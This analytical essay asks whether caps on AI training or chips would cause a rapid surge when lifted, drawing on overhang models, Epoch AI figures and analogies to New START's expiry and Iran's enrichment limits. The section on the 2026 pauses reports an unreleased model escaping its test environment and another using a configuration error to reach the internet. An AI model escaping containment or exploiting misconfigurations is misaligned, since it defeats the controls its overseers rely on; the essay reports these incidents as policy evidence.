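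Developers can also make AI more capable without training a new model. An AI agent consists of a model and software that lets the model run programs, search for information and check its work. Developers can improve that software with ordinary programming and edit the text instructions that guide the agent. A moratorium on data centres or training runs would not restrict this work, and inspectors would find it hard to detect.

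Suppose a model solves half of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, and a test program can reliably recognise a correct solution. If the model's failures are independent, it will solve 75% of the problems with up to two attempts at each, and 87.5% with up to three. The model hasn't changed, but each extra attempt uses more inference.

In practice the gains would usually be smaller. A model that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason, and many tasks have no reliable test. A moratorium that made inference scarce would also slow this work, because developers have to run an agent many times to find out whether a change helps. Some methods, such as coordinating large teams of agents, may not work well until models improve. Developers may already have found the easiest improvements.

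Improvements of this kind contribute less to a sudden jump at the end of a cap than stored chips do, because people can use them while the cap is in force. But much of the software would also work with the next model, so the first model trained after a cap could be more useful from the start than its training compute alone would suggest.

Under a capability ceiling, a model might pass its test in January and exceed the ceiling in December without further training, because it runs with better software. Regulators would have to test the whole agent and repeat the test as the software improved.

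### Caps on use and caps on production

For hardware, the most important distinction is whether a cap restricts what developers do with chips or how many chips exist. Under Gan's equation, compute quadruples during the 12-month pause at the start, and the developer finishes 5.2 months late. If chip production stopped and compute stayed constant during the pause, the developer would still need the full 18 months afterwards and would finish 12 months late. If compute doubled, the delay would be 8.4 months.

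These figures assume that compute returns to its old growth rate as soon as the pause ends. Restarting chip production could take longer, which would add to the delay. The equation also includes no separate improvement in algorithms during the pause, so it overstates the delay if researchers can keep finding better methods on the chips they already have.

Stopping chip production keeps companies from stockpiling, but it also limits services to ordinary users, which the cap was not meant to restrict. Forethought leans towards stopping construction of chip factories and data centres while software improves slowly, partly because chips are easier to add later than to remove.

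A halt to production leaves existing chips in place, and a cap on their use can create an overhang even if nobody adds more. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a company is allowed to spend only 5% of its compute on improving capabilities. If the cap ended and the company raised that share to 50%, it would have ten times as much compute for this research without buying any chips. With an ε of 1/2, research would become about 3.2 times as fast. If the company's total compute had also quadrupled during the cap, research would become about 6.3 times as fast.

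## How quickly AI development could resume

An overhang leads to a surge only if developers can use it quickly. Gan and Davidson assume in their calculations that extra compute speeds up research as soon as a cap ends. But Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the analysis of overhang for AI Impacts, is unsure about both of his conditions for a surge: that the cap ends suddenly and that developers can catch up.

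### Whether a cap would end suddenly

If a cap stays in force and nobody can evade it, the chips that accumulate under it cause no surge. Stein-Perlman considers a sudden end to the cap plausible but far from inevitable.

In his AI Impacts survey of other technologies, Jeffrey Heninger argues that temporary bans rarely end in a rapid buildup. The coalition that won the ban usually still exists when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposes it has lost money and influence. When a ban does end, it is often replaced by rules stricter than those that preceded it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A year later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the ban with guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set conditions for others. The rules have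 loosened since, but they remain stricter than before 1974.

Heninger's argument applies to domestic regulation, where ending a ban takes a new political majority. It is weaker for agreements between countries, because one government can leave without persuading the others. The Soviet Union gave two days' notice before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

### What could slow developers down

Stein-Perlman describes two extreme models of progress after a pause. In one, chips and methods set an underlying curve, and developers jump back to it when they resume. In the other, progress continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. He thinks the truth lies in between but doesn't know where. To narrow it down, he asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if trained in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been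 much weaker, compute can't replace the years of learning in between.

The longest delays would come from hardware that developers still had to build. Epoch AI estimates the time from a decision to invest until the compute is available.

| Size of investment | What the developer needs | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 6 months |
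| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Determined companies can be faster. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. The estimates also date from when Colossus was the largest AI supercomputer Epoch AI knew of, and leading developers have since built or rented much more computing capacity.

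These delays matter most if the cap restricts construction or ends without warning. Otherwise, companies can have new data centres ready for the expiry date.

Developers also need to do some work in sequence. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10^28 operations to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. Suppose a company wants to do a run 100 times as large as the cap allowed. It might first spend two months on a run ten times the cap, then two months studying the results, and then four months on the full run. The final model would be ready eight months after the cap ended. Spare chips could shorten the first run, but they would shorten the study only if AI systems could do much of that work.

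A long cap could also drive away people and money. Heninger points out that new technologies attract both through promises of future success, which a ban makes less believable. Investors might return soon after the ban ended, but winning back researchers who had changed careers, or replacing students who had chosen another field, would take longer. The naval armour and gun industries shrank in a similar way between the world wars. A cap would also interrupt the feedback Stein-Perlman describes, in which better AI systems normally speed further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting talented staff and helping with research.

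Chipmakers would have less reason to invest too. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors such as Nvidia's and the only market for TPUs, Google's AI chips. If a cap reduced demand for these chips, their designers would probably improve them more slowly, so AI developers would have less new hardware to exploit when the cap ended.

All these losses depend on how strict the cap is. If companies could still sell their existing models and expected to train larger ones in a few years, they would have good reason to keep their researchers and go on buying chips.

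### Compute that serves customers

When a cap ended, many of a developer's chips would be busy serving paying customers. Moving those chips to training would reduce revenue and might break contracts or lose customers to a rival. Developers would therefore return to large-scale training more slowly.

A company preparing for the end of a cap can use its chips to serve customers and reassign them to training later, so it doesn't have to keep them idle. Epoch AI notes that developers can keep increasing their training compute for a year or two, even when they add hardware more slowly, by devoting a larger share of their compute to training.

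How much research would speed up depends on how the company divided its compute beforehand. In Gan's scenario, an unrestricted developer spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 45% on customers and 5% on safety. If quadrupling compute doubles research speed, moving all the customer compute to capability research would make that research only about 1.4 times as fast. Under the AI Futures Project's example of minimum shares, the company would spend 5% on capability research and 70% on customers. Moving that 70% to capability research would give it 15 times as much compute and make it almost four times as fast. A rule that pushes compute towards customers therefore leaves more compute to reassign when it ends, although it slows research while it is in force.

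Few companies would abandon all their customers. But a government that had just left an agreement and feared that its rival was racing ahead might care much less about lost revenue, and could order companies to do so.

Developers could also rent compute from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. Such a deal gives a developer capacity that would normally take a year or more to build. But not every developer could do this at once. Chips were already scarce enough in early 2026 to raise rental prices by about 30%.

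### Evidence from other technologies

In a 2023 survey, Heninger examined whether any other technology had shown the pattern that people fear for AI: steady progress, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, then unusually fast progress back to the old trend. The fast progress also had to come from an important input that had kept improving during the pause, as chips might during a pause in AI.

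He examined several hundred graphs from two collections. One has 135 entries, most of which record a product's cost and output over time. The other has 21 case studies of technical progress, many of them based on record performances. When a graph had the right shape, he investigated what caused the pause and what ended it. He also thought of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

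The closest match was the land speed record. Cars became steadily faster until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Speeds did not rise significantly again until 1963. During the gap, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, starting two years of extremely rapid progress. Speeds did not quite reach the pre-war trend before progress stopped again.

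Optical cables fit the expected shape better, with a pause and then a full return to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables required three changes at once. Alcohol in the United States also seemed promising because industry improved greatly during Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, but Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

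He found no good example of overhang, so he concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ended at all.

The survey is good evidence that this pattern is uncommon across technologies, but weaker evidence about what happens after a ban. Heninger doesn't count how many of the pauses he saw had an outside cause. If only a few did, one partial match among them is not a low rate. His measures of cost and performance would also miss a surge in activity, such as the nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962.

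One reply to Heninger is that compute would keep improving for reasons largely unrelated to frontier AI development. His own best case supports this, since armies and airlines paid for better jet engines regardless of a pause in car racing. Heninger accepts that an overhang is more likely when the paused technology accounts for little of the demand for its input, but he doubts that this describes AI.

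Epoch AI's figures partly support the reply. If leading developers use less than half of AI compute, most existing demand comes from elsewhere, including smaller AI companies and social media recommendation systems. Leading developers also use much of their own compute to serve customers, which a cap on training would still allow.

This could soon change. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share is growing. In an illustration from Epoch AI, they start with 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. They would then use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The larger their share, the more a cap on their work would reduce the demand for chips, and the more closely AI would match Heninger's description.

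### The short pauses of 2026

Leading AI companies interrupted parts of their training several times in 2026. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment. The two-week pause covered some reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced the same month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

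OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops.

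Anthropic's delay to pretraining, from November to January, is the longest of these interruptions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Stein-Perlman's second model is right and progress merely resumes at its old rate, the delay will have set Anthropic back six weeks in that race.

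These pauses are too short to reveal much about catch-up. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 4% in 11 days and 17% in six weeks. On Gan's assumption about how research responds to compute, research would be about 2% faster after the first pause and 8% faster after the second. Differences that small would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the pace of research.

Model releases after the pauses don't settle the question either. By early December OpenAI was offering its Astra and Sol 6.2 models to outside developers, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether these models arrived on time without knowing OpenAI's schedule from before the pauses.

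A more direct measure appeared in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for its progress in pretraining, which show how well each model predicts unseen text (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Progress accelerated steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But the August and September pauses affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so faster progress in pretraining doesn't show that OpenAI caught up after them.

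Anthropic's delay had not ended by early December, so it could not yet show how quickly development would resume. The delay is also hard to verify from outside the company. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, the company's own documents are the only source for both the planned date and the delay. Anthropic still released new versions of two of its models on 9 November.

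Amodei expects smaller research projects, which are continuing, to make up for part of the delay but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). His forecast places Anthropic between Stein-Perlman's two extremes, although he is an interested party. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. If they stay there, the company will resume with fewer people working on capabilities.

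The pauses are better evidence of how easily companies can restart. OpenAI still had its staff and chips after 11 days and could continue almost at once. Anthropic also kept its investors. It disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A brief voluntary delay therefore need not damage confidence in the way Heninger expects a ban to. Neither case shows what several years under a compulsory cap would do.

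### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

Faster progress after a cap would leave safety researchers less time to study each new generation of models, and governments and auditors less time to prepare. Stein-Perlman thinks researchers' time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, because they then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with.

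If Gan's scenario starts with a 12-month pause, the developer later covers the second half of the capability range in about two months instead of three. The pause still lowers the total risk of catastrophe, by which Gan means permanently losing control of AI, even if safety research achieves nothing.

The explanation lies in how Gan divides the danger. Part of it comes from operating a model of a given capability, and this part grows with every month that the model is in use. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan assumes that this second part depends on how far capability advances and not on how long the advance takes. Without safety research, the total danger on the way from the first level of capability to the last is

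H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here h(F) is the monthly danger of operating a model of capability F, t′(F) is the time spent per unit of capability, and k(F) is the danger per unit of advance. If the total danger is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets H at 1.386 for development without a pause, which gives a probability of 75%. The 75% figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and many other forecasters put the risk far lower.

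A pause does not change the second integral, because the developer still crosses the same range of capability. It adds danger to the first integral because the developer operates its current model for longer, but it also removes danger because the developer resumes with more compute and so spends less time at every later level.

The model in use at the start is relatively safe, so operating it for another year adds only 0.028 to H. The later models are much more dangerous, and passing through their levels faster reduces H by 0.201. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

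If a pause starts later, the model that exists during it is more dangerous. The next table shows the effect of starting a 12-month pause at different times. Gan gives the results for month 0 and the break-even point, and the other figures follow from the same equations.

| Month in which the pause starts | Danger added while waiting | Danger saved afterwards | Change in probability of catastrophe |
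|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | −4.7 points |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | −4.9 points |
| 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | None |
| 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | +7.7 points |

By month 12.8, operating the current model is more than nine times as dangerous per month as it was at the start. From then on, waiting adds more danger than faster development prevents.

All of this assumes that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed. If a developer advances twice as fast, each month is twice as dangerous but the same progress takes half as long, so the total danger stays the same. If the monthly danger instead rises with the square of speed, perhaps because hurried teams skip tests or miss warning signs, advancing twice as fast would make each month four times as dangerous and double the total.

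After the 12-month pause at the start, development is initially twice as fast as on the original schedule, and about 1.35 times as fast by the end. If the danger of advancing rose with the square of speed and was unchanged at the original speed, the extra speed would add about 0.29 to H, more than the 0.17 that the pause otherwise subtracts from it. The probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to almost 78% instead of falling to 70%.

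Gan's result shows that faster progress isn't automatically more dangerous, because time spent with a dangerous model is also a risk. But nobody has measured how the danger of progress varies with its speed, so the result doesn't show that catching up is safe.

How the developer uses the pause could matter much more. Gan also models a 12-month pause, starting in month 1.5, in which the developer moves its capability-research compute to safety research. If that research is as productive as Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's estimates, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 20%, even though development is faster afterwards.

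## Nuclear warheads after New START expired

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Both governments had known the date for five years, and each had a large reserve of warheads in storage. Yet by early December 2026, neither appears to have announced any increase beyond the old limits. This suggests that a known end date and a ready reserve are not enough to cause a rapid buildup.

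### What the treaty limited

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It also limited each country to a combined total of 800 missile launchers (silos, mobile launchers and submarine tubes) and bombers, deployed or not. Negotiators added this limit to make breakout harder, because spare missiles are of little use without launchers.

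The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, so a country could take a warhead off a missile and keep it without it counting toward the limits. The United States put a single warhead on each of its 400 Minuteman III land-based missiles, which were designed to carry three. Specialists call putting stored warheads back "uploading". Upload capacity, the spare room for these warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, grew as the two countries reduced their deployed forces to meet the limits. In leaving stored warheads unlimited, New START was more like a cap on how developers use their chips than a cap on how many they own.

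Some reductions in launchers were also reversible. The US Navy closed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, or 56 in all, and the Air Force removed nuclear equipment from 41 B-52H bombers. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, repeats Russia's complaint that these conversions were illegitimate and left the United States over the launcher limit.

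New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons. Both countries normally kept those weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the aircraft to count. Either country could have fully loaded its bombers at any time without exceeding the limit of 1,550. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates of about 1,700 deployed warheads on each side, out of roughly 4,000 in total. The counting rule helps explain why these estimates don't imply a violation.

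### How many warheads each country could add

The following estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published as the treaty expired.

| Weapons | Warheads that could be added | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| US Minuteman III missiles in silos | About 400 | Longer than for submarines |
| US Trident II missiles on submarines | 400–500 in practice, 800–900 at most | Many months |
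| US B-2 and B-52 bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for weapons already at the bases |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 | No specific estimate |
| Russian submarine missiles | 200–300 | No specific estimate |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Relatively quick |

The United States could arm its bombers with more nuclear weapons fastest because hundreds of their bombs and cruise missiles are already at the bases. Submarines would have to return to port in turn. Crews would have to work on land-based missiles in silos spread over five states, and some of those missiles would need new equipment to carry and release several warheads, according to The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. The Air Force could also put missiles in 50 empty silos it keeps usable, but that would probably take several years.

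Reopening the 56 submarine tubes would let the fleet carry another 220 to 280 warheads, assuming four or five on each missile, which is roughly the current average. The Federation of American Scientists expects the conversion to take at least several months and possibly years. The tubes would also need missiles. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who runs the Navy's strategic missile programme, told Congress that building more of the current Tridents isn't practical because some parts are obsolete and the industry has shrunk (Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). The next version is due on submarines in 2039, so until then any missiles for the reopened tubes would have to come from the existing stock.

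Filling every available space with weapons has military drawbacks too. If every missile on a submarine carried eight warheads, the crew couldn't fire a missile with only one or two. Keeping live weapons on bombers would make accidents and terrorist attacks more dangerous.

The United States could realistically add 800 to 900 warheads to its existing missiles, and Russia 600 to 700. The treaty prevented these increases, which would take the United States months or years. The quickest way to expand, loading bombers, had always been legal under the treaty. So even a government determined to expand could not have made a sudden large increase on the day the treaty ended, unless it had secretly started beforehand.

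### The approach to expiry

The United States and Russia stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed. Two years later President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States began withholding its own data in response.

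Russia seems to have largely kept that promise. The US State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over at times. But the department had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*).

American officials and legislators were meanwhile preparing for the treaty to expire. In June 2024 a senior White House official, Pranay Vaddi, said that the United States might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years and had to be ready. That December, Congress allowed but did not require the Air Force to restore nuclear equipment to its converted B-52s after the treaty expired. In June 2025 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said they were ready to add warheads to missiles and bombers if ordered, according to Air &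 Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025).

In July 2025, Congress also provided $62 million to reopen submarine tubes after 1 March 2026, a date less than four weeks after the treaty was due to end. As with the British battleships of 1937, a fixed expiry date made it easy to schedule the next step.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. He proposed no inspections. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. "If it expires, it expires," he told The New York Times in January, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*.

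Rose Gottemoeller, who led the U.S. team that negotiated New START, argued for an extra year of the treaty's limits before the Senate Armed Services Committee just before it expired. She said the extra year would give the United States time to prepare for China's nuclear buildup without also facing a Russian "rapid upload campaign". She warned that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began expanding its own deployed forces (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

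The table's estimates show no more spare missile capacity in Russia than in the United States, so her warning depends on Russia adding warheads faster. Russia may well be faster, but public estimates of how long it would take are too vague to check this. The Federation of American Scientists thinks Russia and the United States face similar constraints.

### Statements and talks since February 2026

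As the treaty expired, Axios reported that American and Russian officials in Abu Dhabi had discussed informally observing its limits for six months. A Russian spokesman confirmed the discussions, but the White House press secretary said she knew of no such agreement. Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to resume high-level military talks, which had stopped in 2021.

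*Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that, on the eve of the treaty's expiry, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound on warhead numbers. A week later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia was still respecting the limits, but would do so "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He also expected American restraint for the foreseeable future.

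The United States made no comparable promise. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, pointed out that the country still had undeployed nuclear capacity it could use if the president ordered it. In July Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva blamed the treaty's end on this readiness to use the reserve, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026).

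Six months after expiry, a source told Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. On 11 November, Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization expressed regret that Putin's offer had produced no result (Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026)).

Trump, Putin and President Xi of China then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, these were the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the treaty ended. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits. Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026) noted that their declaration set no dates or procedures for it.

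### Preparations without a visible increase

In February, Dumbacher (2026) wrote in *Nukes Without Limits?* that reopening the closed tubes on US submarines would probably be among the military's first moves. But *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an October article by a naval officer, still lists 20 operational tubes on each Ohio-class submarine, the same number Wolfe gave while the treaty was in force. This suggests that the Navy had not reopened tubes across the fleet by autumn, although it may have started work on some submarines.

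Other American activity since the treaty expired could make a later increase easier, though none of it has put more warheads on missiles. Wolfe testified in April that recent investment had raised the Navy's capacity to process missiles, and called for facilities that could handle a surge. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reported a review of the size of the strategic force.

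The Air Force may also buy land for 120 new silos for Sentinel, the missile due to replace Minuteman III (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). This isn't necessarily an expansion, because the Air Force has to house Sentinel somewhere, and building new silos may be easier than rebuilding old ones. The missile isn't expected before the early 2030s (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*).

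The number of launchers on American submarines is due to fall. The Navy plans to replace its 14 Ohio-class submarines with at least 12 of the Columbia class, which have 16 tubes each. Twelve would have 192 tubes, 31% fewer than the 280 in use under the treaty. Howard puts the reduction at 43% because she starts from the 336 tubes the Ohio class originally had. With eight warheads on each missile, 192 missiles could still carry 1,536 warheads, almost as many as New START allowed for the whole American force. A country can therefore cut its launchers and still have a lot of upload capacity.

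Most forecasts made when the treaty ended were for gradual growth. Dumbacher expected a modest upload over the coming years. She cited estimates that the United States had the capacity to deploy another 1,900 weapons within a decade. The Federation of American Scientists considered a maximum upload highly unlikely, but thought that both countries might add warheads to some systems immediately and to others over several years.

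### What nobody can check without inspections

The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year. On ten of them, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The host country could cover the shells to keep their design secret, but it had to let inspectors see how many there were.

Analysts can count silos, submarines and bombers from satellite images, but they can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. For three years in a row, the State Department reported that it could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit without inspections, although it had detected no breakout. Most of the information about warhead numbers was therefore gone well before the treaty expired.

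New START's expiry also ended the two sides' promise not to interfere with the satellites and other systems they use to watch each other. Dumbacher points out that if an early-warning satellite now malfunctions, analysts may suspect that an attack is under way.

American intelligence would probably notice a Russian increase of several hundred warheads. The State Department was confident that Russia had made no large increase in 2024, when it already had no inspections. A few dozen extra warheads would be much harder to detect, and a government might keep what it found secret. The lack of any public report is therefore better evidence against a large buildup than against a small one.

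Uncertainty might itself increase the number of weapons. Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told Dumbacher that intelligence estimates would widen without inspections. Commanders planning for the upper end of those estimates would probably ask for more forces, even if the other side had added nothing.

### Why no rapid buildup has appeared

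Even if Trump had ordered the military in February to fill the 50 empty silos, they would probably still be empty ten months later. But the Navy could have added warheads to some of its submarines by December, and loading bombers would have taken only weeks, so a shortage of time doesn't fully explain the lack of any announced increase. Both countries had left their bombers unloaded even though the treaty allowed them to load them, so their commanders probably saw little need for more weapons ready to use.

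According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and Russia both planned their replacement missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits. A government that wanted a much larger force would have to change plans it had made over 15 years.

Money alone seems a weak explanation for American restraint. The $62 million for submarine tubes is less than 0.01% of the $946 billion that the Congressional Budget Office expects US nuclear forces to cost over ten years (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2025). Skilled workers and suitable facilities are scarcer than money. American replacement programmes are already late, and the Navy plans to keep at least one old submarine in service longer to cover delays to the Columbia class, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Chief of Naval ops details new Ohio SSBN extension strategy* (2026).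 Elliott thinks the Pentagon wants to avoid any upload that would compete with these programmes.

Fear of the other side's response may also matter. Lavrov explicitly made Russian restraint conditional on American numbers. If the United States put 400 to 500 more warheads on its submarines, that condition would no longer hold, and Russia could add 600 to 700 to its own missiles. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, doubts that the United States would gain anything from an increase that Russia and China then matched. There is no such direct evidence that this fear influences the United States, which never accepted Putin's offer and has deliberately kept the option of uploading.

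China was never a party to New START, and its growing arsenal gives the United States a reason to upload that doesn't depend on the treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by Tandon, estimates that China has at least 600 warheads and has been adding about 100 a year since 2023. The US government has projected that it will have 1,500 by 2035. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, favours a modest upload because a larger Chinese force means more targets for American weapons.

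China's buildup also helped end the treaty, since the Trump administration objected to any agreement that left China out. Concern about China could explain both the American refusal to extend the limits and a later decision to exceed them, much as the threat of war in the 1930s both undermined the naval treaties and drove rearmament. If the United States deploys more warheads in the next few years, China may be the main reason, even though the end of New START will have made it legal.

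If Russia uploaded hundreds of warheads before any American increase, that would be much better evidence that the treaty had been restraining a buildup than an American increase would be. Russia has not cited China's arsenal as a reason to expand its own, and it has said it will hold back as long as the United States does.

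## Iran's enrichment limits and the time needed to rebuild

Unlike New START's limits, the main limits on Iran's nuclear programme broke down years before they were due to end, and the programme then expanded enormously. In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. American negotiators designed the restrictions around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon. They wanted it to be at least a year, so that other governments could notice and respond.

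### How three limits added up to a year

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need 3% to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. To raise the percentage, engineers turn uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Each centrifuge raises the percentage only slightly, so engineers connect a hundred or more in a cascade. They measure enrichment work in separative work units, and an IR-1, Iran's oldest centrifuge model, does about 0.9 units a year.

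Most of the effort of enriching uranium comes at the start, when there is the most unwanted uranium to remove. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has had about 73% of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. The share is 92% for uranium enriched to 20%, and 98% for uranium enriched to 60%.

For ten years, the agreement limited Iran to 6,104 installed centrifuges, of which it could use 5,060 to enrich uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015). For fifteen years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of the enriched gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium.

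The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon. That is about 28 kg of uranium at 90%, and making it from natural uranium takes around 5,360 units of work. The largest stock Iran could keep already represented 945 of those units. Its breakout time in years was therefore about

(5,360 − 945) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) = 4,415 ÷ 4,554 = 0.97

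or between eleven and twelve months. The same arithmetic gives the effect of loosening each limit. The table uses 19,000 centrifuges because Iran had about that many before the agreement, and it treats them all as IR-1s.

| Limits | Work remaining | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| All three as agreed | 4,415 units | 11.6 months |
| 19,000 centrifuges instead of 5,060 | 4,415 units | 3.1 months |
| No limit on the stock of 3.67% uranium | 1,460 units | 3.8 months |
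| 203 kg of stock, but enriched to 20% | 430 units | 1.1 months |
| 19,000 centrifuges and no limit on stock | 1,460 units | 1 month |

Loosening any one of the limits would have cut the breakout time by at least two-thirds. This simplified calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange cascades for higher enrichment and the possibility of reinstalling centrifuges from storage during a breakout. The US government estimated that breakout would take two to three months before the agreement and at least a year under it. Turning the material into a working weapon would take additional time.

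### The dispute over the end dates

The agreement's restrictions were to end in stages over 25 years.

| Date | What was due to end |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The UN resolution behind the agreement, and the power to restore UN sanctions automatically |
| January 2026 | The limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2031 | The limits on stock and enrichment level, and the ban on enrichment at Fordow, an underground site |
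| January 2036 | Special monitoring of the production of centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | Special monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
| No end date | Iran's pledge never to seek nuclear weapons, and ordinary IAEA inspections |

Even before the final text of the nuclear deal, critics in the US Congress warned that it would help Iran get the bomb, as the Institute for Palestine Studies recounts. They objected that Iran could follow the rules, wait, and end up with a larger programme that was legal. Arms Control Wonk's *Iran Deal* (2015) notes that Iran would begin phasing out its IR-1 centrifuges after ten years, and the obvious replacements were better machines. If Iran had replaced all 5,060 with models five times as powerful, its breakout time would have fallen to 2.3 months while the stock limit lasted, and to a little over three weeks once that limit ended in 2031.

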